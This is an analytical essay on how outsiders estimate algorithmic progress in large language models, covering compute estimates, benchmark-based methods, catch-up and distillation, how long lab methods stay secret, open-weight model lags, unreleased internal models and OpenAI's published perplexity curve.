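A loss is useful only if it can be compared with other models' losses on the same text, but OpenAI measured GPT-4's log-perplexity on private code, so outsiders can't make that comparison. They could measure the loss on other text only if the lab showed them the probability the model gives each token. Calculating the two penalty terms of the scaling law also requires the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The loss alone doesn't determine these, because a small model trained on a lot of text may reach the same loss as a large one trained on less. Estimating training compute with C ≈ 6ND also requires both numbers.

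Outsiders can instead estimate compute from the hardware. According to Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If OpenAI achieved 35% of that speed for 95 days, the total is

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

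At 50% of the maximum speed, the estimate would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That uncertainty is tolerable if the leak is accurate, but many models have no leak. Estimates of xAI's largest training run range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs, so an estimate of xAI's efficiency based on one end of that range could be wrong by a factor of ten.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how such errors can affect a conclusion. It analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam test. It separates the effect of compute from algorithmic progress shared across developers, differences between developers and the peculiarities of each model. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. At the frontier, however,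 the study attributes 80 to 90% of performance to compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is five thousand times that, or 4 × 10²⁷. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, but xAI was the only company that anyone suspected of having reached even 10²⁷ in 2025, and Transformer called that claim dubious. The figure for GPT-4.5 is therefore probably several times too high, in which case the study attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. Mertens and colleagues also found GPT-4.5 inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but overstating its compute would make even an efficient model look inefficient. Their main conclusion may still hold, since even a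 500-fold rise in compute is far larger than 7.5.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Anyone with access to a closed model can test it, so researchers have turned from loss to benchmark scores. Individual benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

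score = σ(s(q − d))

where q is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores on it rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests.

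To estimate algorithmic progress, the team related capability to training compute:

q = k ln C + m

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and m is the quality of the methods. Measuring k requires several models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way with a known amount of compute. Two of the five authors work at Google DeepMind, which also funded the study, yet the only families with enough data were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. They gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, m rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

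e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The result depends on which model family is used to set k. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, and its full range runs from 1× to 50×. Estimates based on benchmarks don't require a published loss, but they still require published compute figures.

### Catching up with an earlier model

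Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reached much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after someone has built it, rather than frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the best models.

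Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average of the lines, weighted by his own judgement, gave a 57-fold annual fall, the figure in the post's title. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

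Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can make catch-up faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Researchers normally count only the compute for the small model, so what it gains from the teacher's much larger training run looks like greater efficiency. This may partly explain why Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft 60 times as efficient as small developers, since its Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models.

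Scher's lines are based on few models, so their slopes vary widely, from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Two models released close together can imply an extreme rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute by Epoch AI's estimate. If that rate continued for a year, the efficiency gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

Models can also be left out of the data because their compute is unknown. Scher had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. Including it could have made that line less steep. A critic commenting on the post expected such omissions to make the estimates too low instead. Settling the question would require OpenAI's compute figures.

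### Comparing the estimates

Similar estimates may not support each other if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mocks the apparent agreement between three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year. Two of them, from Epoch AI and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model. The estimates discussed above all concern training, but they also measure different things.

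| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a given loss in pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Efficiency relative to an LSTM, extrapolated to the compute of notable models | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | No single interval |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, at small scale | 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
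| Mertens and colleagues | Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, after allowing for differences between developers | 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | Not stated per year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a given capability, among the most capable models | To 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Least compute needed to match an earlier model | 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (his forecast) |

Patel and Han's low figure and Scher's high ones can both be correct, because Patel and Han's covers small models built by public methods, while Scher's include models that learned from larger ones. Patel and Han's narrow range accounts for noise in their experiment but not for uncertainty about whether the result applies to frontier models. Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says his guess might change from day to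 day.

### What the estimates leave out

Post-training is the largest gap in the published data. Epoch AI found too little public information on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Anthropic has suggested that it triples each year, but called the figure informal and gave no reasoning. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, so an analyst who counts only pretraining compute will mistake any gains from extra post-training compute for algorithmic progress.

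GPT-5 shows how much this can matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives it a capability of 2.65 in its "high" setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, the difference is equivalent to a 28-fold rise in effective compute:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) ≈ 28

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. But OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to reason before answering, which GPT-4.5 does not do. Someone who ignored this difference and looked only at pretraining would conclude that OpenAI's methods had become more than 28 times as efficient in half a year.

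Reasoning uses compute each time someone asks a question, and C doesn't include that compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning on and 41 with it off, according to a comment on Scher's post. The nine extra points required no further training. If a lab gets higher scores by letting its models think for longer, part of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from using more compute per question.

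Different labs may also be improving at different rates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that a single rate for the whole industry is a simplification, because a frontier company may keep its innovations from spreading. Efficiency also varies within a company. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A lab's measured progress therefore depends partly on which models it releases. Methods that a lab has tested but not yet used in a released model do not affect any of these estimates.

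## How long unpublished methods stay secret

Publication lag, the time between a result inside a lab and its first public description, partly determines how much the estimates of algorithmic progress miss. Outsiders can rarely measure this lag because labs seldom say when they got a result. The best-dated cases are GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model. In both cases, a usable description became public roughly a year after the earliest date outsiders can establish for the work, and neither description came from OpenAI.

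### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in early August 2022, 218 days before releasing it on 14 March 2023, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's own report left out the model's design, but on 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis published an account based on leaked information. It described a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

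That account appeared 118 days after the release and 336 days, or 11 months, after training ended. The full lag was longer, because OpenAI had to choose the design before training began. If the run took 90 to 100 days, as the leaked figures suggest, OpenAI had settled the design by about May 2022, roughly 14 months before outsiders read about it.

OpenAI did not confirm the leaked account. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive showed a slide about a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", which many people took to be GPT-4. This is weak corroboration, since Nvidia could have taken the number from the leak. The leak gave rivals a description of what OpenAI had built but, unlike DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, little of the experimental evidence behind the company's choices.

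### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's work on reasoning left more public traces before its release. In 2023 the company published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step in a solution, and it hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for his poker-playing programs. Cloutier and colleagues say both were signs of work on reasoning. News reports then revealed the project well before OpenAI did.

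| Date | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reported on Q*, an OpenAI project whose model could solve some school-level mathematics problems |
| July 2024 | Reuters reported that the project, now called Strawberry, used a special form of post-training to improve reasoning |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI released o1-preview and said that it used reinforcement learning, but withheld the method |
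| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of its own reasoning model without a technical report |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek released the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 and described how it trained the model |
| 17 September 2025 | *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper |

OpenAI showed that o1 scored higher with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

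DeepSeek's paper supplied a working method. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. The program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct, and the training algorithm compared it with the rest of the group:

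advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero was given no human examples of reasoning at this stage, but its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek trained R1 itself with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start and further rounds of training afterwards. The paper also reported that two more elaborate approaches, rewarding individual steps and searching through a tree of possible solutions, had not worked well for DeepSeek.

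DeepSeek publicly described R1's method 130 days after o1-preview and about 14 months after the first report on Q*. The second figure is closer to a publication lag, but it assumes that Q* already used something like o1's method, and the technique may have changed during the project. If only peer-reviewed papers count, the gap after o1-preview is 370 days. The review did lead DeepSeek to give more detail about its data and to answer questions about whether it had copied OpenAI's models.

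### What DeepSeek's replication proves

A method sufficient to produce a strong reasoning model was public by January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI had used the same method. DeepSeek's failure with step-by-step rewards, for instance, doesn't show that OpenAI failed with them too. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is unusually direct evidence of overlap, though DeepSeek may have missed other ideas.

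R1 also scored 12.1 points below o1 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score for reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The gap may have come from methods that OpenAI kept private or from a difference in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and gives a speculative figure ten times higher for o1.

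A replication therefore limits how long rivals could have gone without any adequate method, but not how long the first lab's own method stays secret. The first lab may also have replaced that method by then. OpenAI, for example, had announced o3 a month before DeepSeek described R1.

Announcing a result can speed up replication even when the lab withholds the method. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs also followed o1 with similar models within months.

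### Distillation as another explanation

A rival can also catch up by distilling a better model, which gives it some of that model's abilities without revealing how the original lab produced them. If distillation explained R1's performance, DeepSeek's speed in catching up would be weak evidence of how fast methods spread.

Distillation probably doesn't explain most of what R1-Zero learned. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it to copy, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with automatic rewards instead of worked solutions. During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain the underlying model could have included text written by OpenAI's models. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley got similar improvements from a much smaller model on a number puzzle.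 Their result is better evidence that the published method works than DeepSeek's assurance.

Distillation is effective, though. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude.

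ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an attempt by the think tank IFP to measure how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the observed lag of about seven, but IFP had little evidence for calibrating its estimate, and part of it was the R1 experiments. Epoch AI is more cautious and guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but not ten times. A distilled model may do well on the benchmarks its developer had in mind and worse elsewhere, and developers still need their own reinforcement learning for models to reason well across many kinds of task.

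The labs have since made distillation harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. A longer lag would suggest that distillation contributed a good deal to their earlier pace, but the United States was also tightening access to rented chips, so the lag alone wouldn't show which restriction had caused it.

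### What open-weight developers still publish

Developers of open-weight models still describe designs that frontier labs keep private. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) all published detailed technical reports on flagship models in 2026.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | GLM-5 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | About 1 trillion | 744 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 49 billion | 32 billion | 40 billion |
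| Pretraining tokens | More than 32 trillion | About 15 trillion, after 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 | 28.5 trillion |
| Methods described | Compressed attention for long texts; the Muon optimiser | Joint training on text and images; reinforcement learning for teams of agents | DeepSeek's sparse attention; reinforcement learning that doesn't wait for slow tasks to finish |

The reports let outsiders do the kind of calculation that was possible for GPT-3. For Kimi K2.5, the 6ND rule gives

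6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 30.5 × 10¹² ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

which is close to the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists for the model. Epoch AI's table has no training compute at all for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out within six weeks of Kimi K2.5.

The training data remain the least open part. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Outsiders can learn how many tokens Z.ai used for GLM-5 but cannot recreate the dataset. Better data may account for much of algorithmic progress, so even these reports omit something important.

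Outsiders can time the spread of a method when its publication date is certain. On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek released a model with its sparse attention, which saves computation by having each token attend to only some earlier tokens. Z.ai released GLM-5, which uses the same method, four and a half months later, on 11 February 2026. DeepSeek took about as long to release its reply to o1, although OpenAI had not published o1's method. This suggests that much of the delay between one lab's model and another's comes from engineering and training, which take months even with full instructions. But two cases can't establish that secrecy made no difference, particularly as DeepSeek had described its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, before o1 came out.

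Frontier labs can read these reports too, so an outsider can assume that OpenAI and Anthropic have at least the published methods, but can't tell how much better their private ones are.

### Why a lag in capability isn't a lag in methods

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better.

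This test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the scores, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If catching up instead requires a higher estimated score, the average lag rises to six months. By this stricter standard, Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, had passed GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released the previous August, but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released in November.

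The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other estimates depend on the task. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests of cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for cyber skills and for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

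| Estimate, 2026 | What the models did | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Tasks of increasing length | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

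The shorter figures are probably too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Epoch AI also leaves out models that closed labs haven't released.

None of these figures measures how long a method stays secret. An open-weight developer can know how a rival built its model and still lack the chips to match it. GPT-4's design leaked in July 2023, but Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 405B until a year later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine-learning benchmark, identifies Llama 3.1 405B as the first open-weight model to replicate GPT-4's capability. DeepSeek published a method with R1 four months after o1-preview's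 release, but needed another four months to match o1-preview's scores. With distillation, a developer may match a model's scores without ever learning its method.

Cloutier and colleagues claim that catching up takes half as long in each new era of language models. They define the eras as early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. But they measured catching up by benchmark scores, and they chose the benchmarks separately for each era. Even if the trend is real, better distillation could have caused it without the labs' methods becoming any less secret.

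Leads among all developers have shortened as well. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, while the median lead since February 2024 has lasted about seven weeks. Leads are shorter partly because labs now release models more often, so two labs with entirely different methods could keep replacing each other at the top.

### Staff moves, leaks and shared suppliers

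Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever". The most obvious way for a method to spread is for someone who knows it to change jobs. Epoch AI notes that people move from OpenAI to Mistral and vice versa. Confidentiality agreements can't easily stop a new employee from steering colleagues away from an experiment they saw fail at their old lab. Ideas also spread through gossip, and ChinaTalk mentions house parties in San Francisco as one source.

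Methods also spread through suppliers. Frontier labs pay outside companies for specialised datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. ChinaTalk says these companies often sell the same products more widely and much more cheaply some months later. A lab that buys them gets part of what its rivals trained on, even if those rivals published nothing about it.

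Leaks more often reveal that a model exists than how it works. In March 2026, a badly configured content system exposed about 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, according to GenAI Works' *Anthropic's secret model just leaked*. A draft blog post among them described Claude Mythos, a model larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so rivals learned about its abilities slightly early, but not how to build it. The GPT-4 leak revealed more because it included the model's design.

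Labs can also reach the same idea separately. Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Its report, like R1's, described reinforcement learning with fairly simple rewards and no tree search, so two Chinese developers had evidently found similar methods at about the same time. The discoveries weren't fully independent if both developers followed the same hints from OpenAI, as they may have, but neither needed the other's paper.

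Some evidence suggests that methods don't always spread, even among wealthy American labs. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI's Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models because it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If so, xAI didn't get those methods in time, despite having plenty of chips and access to the same pool of researchers. The evidence is indirect, since a badly chosen data mixture could have had the same effect.

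Rivals may need months or years to use a secret after they learn it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge points out that Soviet spies obtained details of the atomic bomb's design before the first American test, but the Soviet Union needed another four years to build one. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that even a developer that instantly understood a rival's new method might need a three-month training run to benefit from it, while the rival continued to improve.

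### How far internal models run ahead

Labs hold finished models for some time before releasing them. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days, and it announced o3 117 days before releasing it in April 2025. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Claude Fable, the public model based on Mythos. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the American lead over China to allow for such delays, but calls this a personal estimate.

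Anthropic also published scores for a version of Mythos that it was withholding, which allows a rare measurement of the gap in ability between a lab's private and public models. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces the scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Mythos scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, scored 53.4%. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already on sale, scored 95.2%. A large gap between a lab's private and public models may therefore show that its public model was weak in one area, not that its private model was far ahead of everyone else's. The programming result is more impressive because GPT-5.4 scored only 57.7% on those tasks. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show how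 much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from a larger model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models made a lasting acceleration much harder to dismiss. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, a small change compared with METR's range. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully check those conclusions.

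Mills (2026) makes the broadest claim. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), she reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

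Two dozen sources make it hard to dismiss the story as one employee's exaggeration. But Mills names none of them and doesn't say how many had used the models themselves. Some may have heard the same account from the same colleagues. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think the new model is a modest improvement. Mills gives no scores or training dates to support "far more powerful", so readers can't estimate how many months of progress it represents.

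The companies' replies give the story some support. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company denied in its reply that stronger models exist. Both have also credited unreleased models with new mathematical results, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes OpenAI figures that show its next internal model ahead of GPT-6.2. The labs therefore very likely have better models than they sell, but how much better is much less certain, and Mills' account does not show whether the improvement came from new methods or more compute.

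Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that faster progress would widen the gap between internal and public models even if the delay before release stayed the same. If models improve by one point a month on some index, a four-month delay leaves the public model four points behind, and if they improve by two, it is eight points behind. He also expects the delay to grow, because preparing a model for the public requires safeguards, legal work and training for uses like designing slides, none of which helps a lab build its next model. A lab that expected to profit more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling its current model might skip this work. His argument is about incentives, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on selling access to their models to pay for chips.

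## Progress figures and results released without methods

Outsiders can't test a model that a lab keeps to itself, so they depend on what the lab reports. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported unusually detailed figures on their internal progress but said very little about their methods.

Outside tests had become less useful by then. The title of a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), describes the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had also argued that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

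### OpenAI's pretraining curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on the company's internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training, so every model predicts the same text.

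The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity is

(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 3 ≈ 1.03

Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The table converts OpenAI's figures in the same way, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

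| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

These differences add up over a passage. GPT-4 and the mathematics model differ by 0.15 per token, so over 100 tokens of code, the newer model gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high.

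Pachocki considers this the best single measure of progress because he thinks pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and later training mainly draws them out. He writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to the 0.76 model. Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki also concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The curve shows outsiders that OpenAI's pretrained models got better at prediction, but they can't use it to forecast what the next one will be able to do.

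### The flat years and the steep one

The curve is nearly flat for a long stretch. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the points on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than both, about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year after it. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for the next internal model.

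Pachocki calls the 2026 improvement a "steep acceleration". He attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The curve can be used to check what outsiders said about pretraining without loss figures. In March, Lee (2025) described GPT-4.5 in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that* as showing both the power and the limits of pretrained models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Both views fit OpenAI's curve. Scores were rising quickly while the company's pretraining loss hardly moved, so post-training probably produced most of its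 gains. But Epoch AI's index covers every developer, and the curve supports this explanation only for OpenAI.

It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's pretraining methods had stalled. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the gain over the two and three-quarter years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be

2.7^2.75 ≈ 15

OpenAI could have used such a gain to match GPT-4's loss with smaller, cheaper models, which would leave its curve flat. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't making each model as large as it could.

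The essay gives no training compute, parameter counts or token counts, so outsiders can't tell whether methods stalled or the models used less compute. They can't interpret the 2026 improvement either, because OpenAI credits both research and compute without saying how much each contributed.

### Problems with the measure

Part of the curve's shape may come from a change of tokenizer. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for the switch to a new one with GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a file is 273 and the old tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 270 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.01, even though the model is no worse. That change is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an uncorrected switch could have hidden progress made after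 GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file avoids this problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that labs may need to report their results this way.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

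The choice of text matters too. Pachocki says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities, because of what OpenAI trained them on. The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, the loss on its internal code would probably fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose.

Pachocki lists four limitations himself:

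- Labs use different test sets and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress outside pretraining. In particular, reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

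The curve is hard to convert into effective compute because its minimum loss is unknown, so the same two published losses could represent very different amounts of progress. The GPT-4 report used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the minimum. As an illustration, suppose b is −0.1. If c is 0.5, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes (0.41 / 0.26)¹⁰, or about 95 times as much effective compute. If c is 0.6, it takes (0.31 / 0.16)¹⁰, or about 750 times as much.

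According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Suleyman also said that labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft could still make one comparison, because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer. Mowshowitz quotes a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the pretrained version of Microsoft's MAI-2 model, a result Suleyman put in the same range as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can conclude that Microsoft's pretrained model was close to one of OpenAI's, but they can't tell whether Microsoft needed more compute to build it, and they can't repeat the test without access to OpenAI's code.

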